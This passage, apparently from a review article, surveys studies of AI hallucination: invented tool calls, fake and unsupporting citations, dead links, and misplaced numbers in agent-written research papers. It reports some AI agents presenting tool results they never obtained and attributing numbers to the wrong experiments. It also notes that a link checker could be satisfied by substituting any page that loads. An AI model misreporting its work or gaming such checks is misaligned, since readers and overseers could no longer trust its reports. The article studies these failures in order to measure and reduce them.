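2. They repeated the training with school mathematics problems, which involve no tools. The rate rose again.
3. They compared ordinary models with reasoning versions, some of which had a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off.
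4. They trained Qwen2.5 on the tool tasks with and without a written reasoning step. With no tools available, the error rate rose from 34.8% to 41.4% without the step and to 90.2% with it.

The reasoning version did worse in all eight pairs of models, but the gap was usually much smaller in large models. The table gives error rates for four of the pairs.

| Model | No tool: ordinary | No tool: reasoning | Irrelevant tool: ordinary | Irrelevant tool: reasoning |
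|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek (671B) | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 (1T) | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

Yin and colleagues conclude from the fourth experiment that reasoning, more than reinforcement learning in general, drives the increase. That is plausible, but the model with the reasoning step also learned the tool task much better, with a reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, and this may be why its behaviour changed more. The prompt in the irrelevant-tool test also instructs the model to make function calls, which probably raises the error rates of both versions.

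Instructing the trained model not to use unavailable tools only slightly reduced its error rate when it had no tools, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusals reduced the error rate to 55.8%, but the model's reward on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Later studies suggest that the surrounding software also contributes to these failures. Gurram found that in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, agents reported tool results without running any tool. This happened mainly because the software accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same output, then ended the run before executing the call. ChemCrow avoids this by stopping the model's output after each call.

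*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) counted 322 invented tools or inputs across ten commercially hosted models. The models called invented tools mostly when they wrote their requests as unconstrained text. Some leading models made no such errors with a single list of tools but did when the list combined tools from several servers, where tool names can clash.

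Neither study compared the same model with and without reasoning, so they don't refute the Reasoning Trap. But they suggest that developers can prevent some of the harm without retraining the model. A program can check every call against the list of real tools and reject any call to a tool that isn't on it. This check can't catch a valid input that is wrong for the task, such as Manchester in a question about London.

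### Evidence about causes

Step-by-step annotation shows how often each fault occurs in realistic use, but is weaker evidence that the fault caused the final error. For example, Llama's statements were less accurate when it cited irrelevant passages, but possibly because questions that are hard to search for are also hard to answer. Comparing answers with and without retrieval shows the combined effect of all 16 passages, not the effect of each one.

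Changing one thing while keeping the model and question the same gives much better evidence of cause, as long as the answers don't vary too much between runs. But the researchers decide how often the fault occurs, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to normal use. In Han and colleagues' test of health questions, a correct page raised accuracy by 9.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 39.9. If a system retrieved one such page per question, correct pages would have to outnumber wrong ones by more than four to one for retrieval to improve accuracy. The annotation study can't show whether real searches reach that ratio, because most of its irrelevant passages were probably true.

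Researchers can combine the two designs by finding a weak step, changing it and measuring the final output again. After tracing most of AI-Q's errors to its orchestrator, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher agent's notes with excerpts from the original sources, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to about 70% and did not significantly affect report quality. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. After the second change, the orchestrator's share of the remaining errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, as expected if it had been causing many of them.

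## Audits of citations and of systems in use

In an audit, researchers collect what a search-connected model or research agent has written and check whether the references exist and support the text, and whether the numbers match their source. Most audits still use questions that researchers wrote or collected, but they don't need an answer key, so they can cover long answers and unsolved problems, which benchmarks mostly leave out.

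### From invented references to real ones

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) asked models without retrieval to answer literature-review questions and list the papers they relied on, then checked whether papers with those titles existed. The table gives the share of listed papers that did not exist.

| Model | Computer science | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 78.1% | 96.6% |
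| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| OpenScholar (8B) | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4o's range as 78% to 90%, slightly lower than in the table. These rates are for 2024 models working from memory, and few people would now use a model that way to find papers.

OpenScholar cited no invented papers because its main model can cite only what the search returned, which leaves it little opportunity to invent one. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, the Semantic Scholar database and the web, and a second model reranks the passages by relevance. The main model then writes a draft in which each citation is a number that points to one of those passages. It writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Finally, it adds citations to claims that need them but lack them.

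It can still cite the wrong passage. Asai and colleagues measured this with citation F1, which combines precision, *P*, the share of citations that support their sentence and are needed there, with recall, *R*, the share of sentences needing support that have it:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

They tested the systems on 100 computer science questions, and scored correctness with checklists that experts had written.

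| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar's own 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 |

Ordinary retrieval accounts for more than half of GPT-4o's gain in correctness. Some of the gain may not reflect better factual accuracy, because 40% of the correctness score depends on general qualities such as length and the use of citations. The citation F1 scores are low for a system with no invented references, although Asai and colleagues warn that the measure is strict, because a claim without its own citation may be covered by one in the next sentence. Reranking mattered most for citations. Without it, the 8B model's citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 28.2. One might expect such a drop, because medical experts in Kim and colleagues' study of retrieval found many irrelevant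 passages.

Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers to 108 questions with answers written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answer in 70% of comparisons, OpenScholar's 8B model in 51%, and GPT-4o without retrieval in 32%. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, but length doesn't seem to explain the preference. When the researchers shortened the answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o to about human length, the scientists still preferred them or called it a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full versions.

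These ratings are good evidence that scientists find the answers useful, but weak evidence that the citations are right. The experts spent about five minutes on each evaluation, which is too little time to read the cited papers. In a sample of 59 written explanations of the experts' preferences, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. *Nature* accepted the paper in 2026. The announcement from Ai2, the institute behind OpenScholar, still lists irrelevant citations and invented sources as common faults of general-purpose systems (*Now in Nature*, 2026).

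### Real sources that do not support the claim

SourceCheckup is a program for measuring citation support in medical answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used it on seven models, and three members of the team had also created ClashEval, the test with altered documents. An earlier version, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describes four steps:

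1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a web page. The 1,200 pages came in equal numbers from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists web addresses as sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements, and software downloads every source that loads.
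4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. Six statements and two sources make twelve comparisons. A statement counts as supported if at least one source backs it, even if the answer attached a different source to it.

Three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources to test the last step. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, while any two doctors agreed 85% of the time on average. This comparison favors GPT-4, because a majority view is less erratic than one doctor's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time, so it was roughly as reliable as another doctor. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements by the search-connected GPT-4 that the program had marked as unsupported, and confirmed that 105 were unsupported.

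| Model | Addresses that work | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Bing search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Search reduced GPT-4's broken web addresses by about 97%, but it reduced the share of statements that were unsupported by only 47%. The number of unsupported statements per answer fell even less, from about 2.4 to 1.9, because answers with search were longer. The 2025 version of the study, which used 800 questions and the newer GPT-4o with web search, found almost the same thing. About 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

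Many of the unsupported statements had no source at all. GPT-4 with search listed no sources in over 20% of its answers, although the prompt asked for them, and every statement in such an answer counts as unsupported. If those answers were of average length, they account for roughly two-thirds of the unsupported statements. Readers can notice a missing source more easily than a misleading one. When GPT-4 with search gave working web addresses, only 4% led to pages that supported nothing in the answer, compared with 44% for GPT-4 without search.

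The type of question also made a large difference. With search, GPT-4 fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages but only around 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Reddit questions are more open-ended and need several sources. Another likely reason is that GPT-4 with search could sometimes find the page a question came from, since it cited the Mayo Clinic more often than any other site. The Reddit figure is probably closer to what patients would get.

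### Research agents and the wrong paper

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, June 2026) audited newer models that search repeatedly before answering. The benchmark contains 12,553 unsettled biomedical research questions, such as whether drugs that act on the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. Because the questions have no accepted answers to reproduce, a model has to find its own evidence. Each model could use ten tools, including searches of PubMed and clinical trial registries, for up to ten rounds.

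The citation audit covers three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. They produced 4,863 citations, of which about 35, or 0.7%, were to works that do not exist. Jeong's first count of invented citations was more than ten times too high because it treated a database's temporary failure to respond as a missing record. The same error can occur in any automated audit of references.

Jeong then used two language models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, to judge from the title and abstract of each real source whether it supported the claim.

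| Model that wrote the citation | Real citations | Unsupporting, GLM judge | Unsupporting, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and cited a real PubMed record number, but the record belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The effectiveness figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, so a fact-checker who looked only at the claim would have missed the wrong citation, as would a reader who checked only that the link worked.

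The headline rate of 15.9% depends on the judge and mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which wrote 72% of the citations. Judging from abstracts could also inflate the rate, because a paper may support a claim only in its results tables, but this effect seems small, since a check of 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%. However, reviewers without medical expertise found fewer bad citations in a sample than the models did, and no medical experts have yet checked the verdicts.

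The GLM judge rated only 37.4% of real citations as fully supporting their claim and 46.7% as partly supporting it. A partial rating can mean that the abstract leaves out a detail or that the claim goes further than the paper. Claims that go too far resemble the overly broad summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee found, and they can occur even when the citation's link works.

Jeong also had a language model write reference answers to help draft the marking checklists. Almost all of the sources in these answers existed, but about 74% did not support the claims they were cited for. A benchmark that treated such answers as correct would penalise models for citing better papers.

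#### Agents that stop searching

Agents with search tools don't always use them. On a set of 525 harder questions, GLM-5.1 made no tool call in 65% of cases and DeepSeek-V4 in 62%, compared with only 22% for Qwen3.6. In these cases, the models either declined to answer or answered from memory.

Jeong compared answers with and without tools by using a checklist for each question. It lists facts to mention, uncertainties to acknowledge, claims to back with evidence and mistakes to avoid. The score is

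score = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the importance of item *i*, from 1 to 3, and *vᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. An answer passes at 0.5. On the 657 questions that all three open models had originally failed, GLM-5.1 passed 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without. GPT-5.5 passed 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without.

Tools probably helped GPT-5.5 a little and did not help GLM-5.1, which often ignored them. Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage, partly because the confidence intervals overlap, but a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap. GPT-5.5's gain of about 39 questions has a *p*-value of about 0.03 in a standard test for two proportions.

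### Dead and invented web addresses

OpenBioRQ's agents searched databases in which every paper has a fixed identifier. Commercial systems often cite ordinary web pages, and links to these fail more often. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems in April 2026. Their software requested each page and, if it didn't load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They classed a dead link with a saved copy as stale and one without as hallucinated.

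| System | Addresses | Dead | Of all addresses: stale | Of all addresses: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |

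Gemini's deep research agent, which writes long reports after many searches, cited an average of 113 web addresses per question. At the rate it invented addresses, a typical report would contain about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent cited an average of 41, of which one or two were invented.

Rao and colleagues pool the results from the two agents and conclude that deep research systems invent addresses more often than simpler search systems (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But 73% of the agents' addresses came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than the simpler systems did on average. Results from two agents that differ this much don't support a general conclusion about deep research systems.

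The Wayback Machine is also an imperfect test of whether a model invented an address, because it has never saved many obscure pages. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but a real page that was never saved and has since disappeared would count as hallucinated. Scientific sources may be especially likely to be miscounted in this way if they are on small departmental sites. The stale addresses are less worrying, because the model probably found a page that later went offline.

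In a second test, three newer systems answered questions from 32 fields. The share of dead addresses was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

#### Letting the model check its links

Dead links are easy to detect automatically, so Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that a model can call. It reports whether a link is live, dead but archived, probably hallucinated or of unknown status. The model then replaces the bad links and checks again. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

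The exact final rates are uncertain, because the paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses as hallucinated, which is inconsistent with only 0.6% being dead. The improvement is large either way, but it depends on the model. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, in some cases over 14 rounds.

This method fixes dead links, which is easier than ensuring that cited pages support the claims. A model can pass the urlhealth check by replacing a dead link with a link to any page that loads, whether or not that page supports the claim. The researchers did not measure support before and after the correction, so models may have replaced some invented addresses with real but irrelevant ones.

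### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Some agents now run experiments and write papers about the results. Most numbers in such a paper can be checked against the agent's own output files. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) made this comparison for papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Only 21 of the 135 papers had passed an AI judge's integrity checks.

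The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. After they set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 211 claims about results remained:

| Label | Claims |
|---|---|
| The files contain this result | 158 |
| The number belongs to a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| The files don't contain the number | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported claims, 47 used a number that was in the files but described something else. The researchers estimated this share at 81% after adjusting for how they had chosen the sample. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline method had achieved. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of extra quantum operations, when the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. The other six numbers were not in the files, but they may not be inventions, since an agent could have calculated a value without saving it.

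These errors closely resemble the vaccine citation in OpenBioRQ, where the source is real but does not support the claim. In the two labelled samples, a program that only checked whether the claimed number appeared somewhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the words around the number. If *C* is the set of words near the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words that label a matching number in a file, the score is

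*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

The numerator counts the words they share, and the denominator lowers the score for long, general labels that match almost anything. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. It certifies a claim only if *s* is at least 0.12 and the real value scores higher than every false one. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It rejected a reported result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, because the best match was a configuration setting.

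Of the 85 claims that the checker certified, 78 were correct matches. But it certified only about a third of the claims that the files supported, and most of the claims it left uncertified were sound, so failing the check is not a sign of misconduct. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all of the supported claims, but also 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers. Of the 52 claims that both methods accepted, 51 were correct.

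The checker certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% of those from the other seven agents. When two models judged the integrity of a sample of 30 papers, the original judge, a GPT-6 model, passed six, and a second judge based on Claude passed 12, but both rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest.

### OpenAI's measurements of ChatGPT

Developers can audit real conversations, which outside researchers rarely see. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reports error rates on prompts that represent ChatGPT traffic. With browsing on for both models, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's factual claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. The improvement therefore comes from the newer model or the way it uses search, not from adding search.

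OpenAI also tested five models with browsing on three public sets of prompts, which ask for things like biographies and explanations of general topics. Their error rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. Even the highest is less than half of o3's rate on ChatGPT traffic, so tests on public prompts may understate the errors that users see. Neither set of results is specific to science, and questions about rare compounds or recent trials could well produce more errors.

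GPT-5-thinking-mini had a 26% error rate on SimpleQA without browsing. Comparing that rate with the browsing figures above wouldn't show the effect of browsing, because SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be difficult, while the browsing figures count every claim in a long answer, including easy ones.

### How audits fit with benchmark gains

Benchmarks often show large gains from retrieval. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, raters compared models' answers to 130 neurology questions with official guidelines. Each model answered every question four times. GPT-4o's share of correct answers rose from 60% to 87% when it could search a set of documents, and its share of clearly wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%. A Llama model that searched the web got 67% right and 11% wrong.

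This is consistent with the audits, because the neurology raters judged whether the answer was right, not whether a cited source supported it. A model can also answer and cite well on a question that one document clearly answers but do both badly on an open question, as GPT-4's results on the Mayo Clinic and Reddit questions suggest.

Audits give the better estimate of how often faulty citations and numbers reach readers, at least for the models and questions they cover. They are much weaker evidence about what caused a fault, because most don't test the same system without search. SourceCheckup comes closest. It tested GPT-4 with and without search on the same questions, but the prompts differed slightly and the version with search wrote longer answers. Comparing two audits gives even weaker evidence about causes. OpenScholar's 2024 baseline and OpenBioRQ differ in their models, fields and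 questions, so the drop from about 95% invented references in biomedicine to 0.7% can't all be due to search.

Search still very likely caused most of that drop, because the drop is so large and a model that copies an identifier from a search result doesn't have to recall one. Unsupported claims have not dropped comparably. Better search products also can't keep invented references out of the literature if authors don't use these products or don't check the output. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of non-existent references is for 2025, when search-connected models were already widely available.

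### Linking each claim to its evidence

Readers can ask whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds a third question, whether the source is good enough for the reader's purpose. A list of references at the end of an answer mainly helps readers check that the sources exist. Checking support requires a link from each claim to the passage behind it, and judging whether a source is good enough requires information about the study, such as its design, date and population.

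A model can overstate evidence even when its citation is accurate. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, reviewers examined updates that two models had drafted for a lymphoma guideline. Both models overstated evidence, and Gemini often presented early-stage results as grounds for standard treatment. A specialist could notice this by following a link to the trial, but a patient might be able to confirm only that the source was real.

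Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents build a graph of their evidence as they write. Unlike the knowledge graphs in earlier sections, it doesn't store general facts. It connects each claim in the report to the reasoning steps and source passages behind it, and labels each connection as support, contradiction or another relation. The researchers suggest four measures of how easily someone could audit the result:

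- **Coverage** is the number of claims with a complete path back to a source, divided by the number of claims.
- **Soundness** is the share of cited claim–source pairs in which the source really supports the claim, according to a score that must exceed a set threshold.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the number of conflicts between sources that the report mentions, divided by the number that exist.
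- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

Measuring coverage and soundness separately is useful because a system can raise coverage without raising soundness. OpenScholar's last step, which adds citations to finished sentences, may do this. Measuring contradictions would also catch a fault that citation audits miss: a report can cite every source accurately but leave out the studies that disagree.

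Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an invented report of three claims and four sources. Without explicit links, the report scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, and with them it scores 1 on all three. These scores are not experimental results. Nobody has yet shown that an agent that builds such a graph makes fewer errors, or that experts can check its reports faster.

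The hardest part is deciding whether a source supports a claim. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* also proposes having software check the individual claims in a medical answer. But the software that makes these decisions is usually another language model. In the audits, GPT-4 matched doctors fairly well on short medical statements. Two judges put OpenBioRQ's rate of bad citations at 15.9% and 10.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 40% of the misplaced numbers in agents' papers. An automatic label of "supported" could therefore make a wrong citation look more trustworthy. Showing the exact passage next to the claim is safer, because readers can then check whether it supports the claim without trusting the label.
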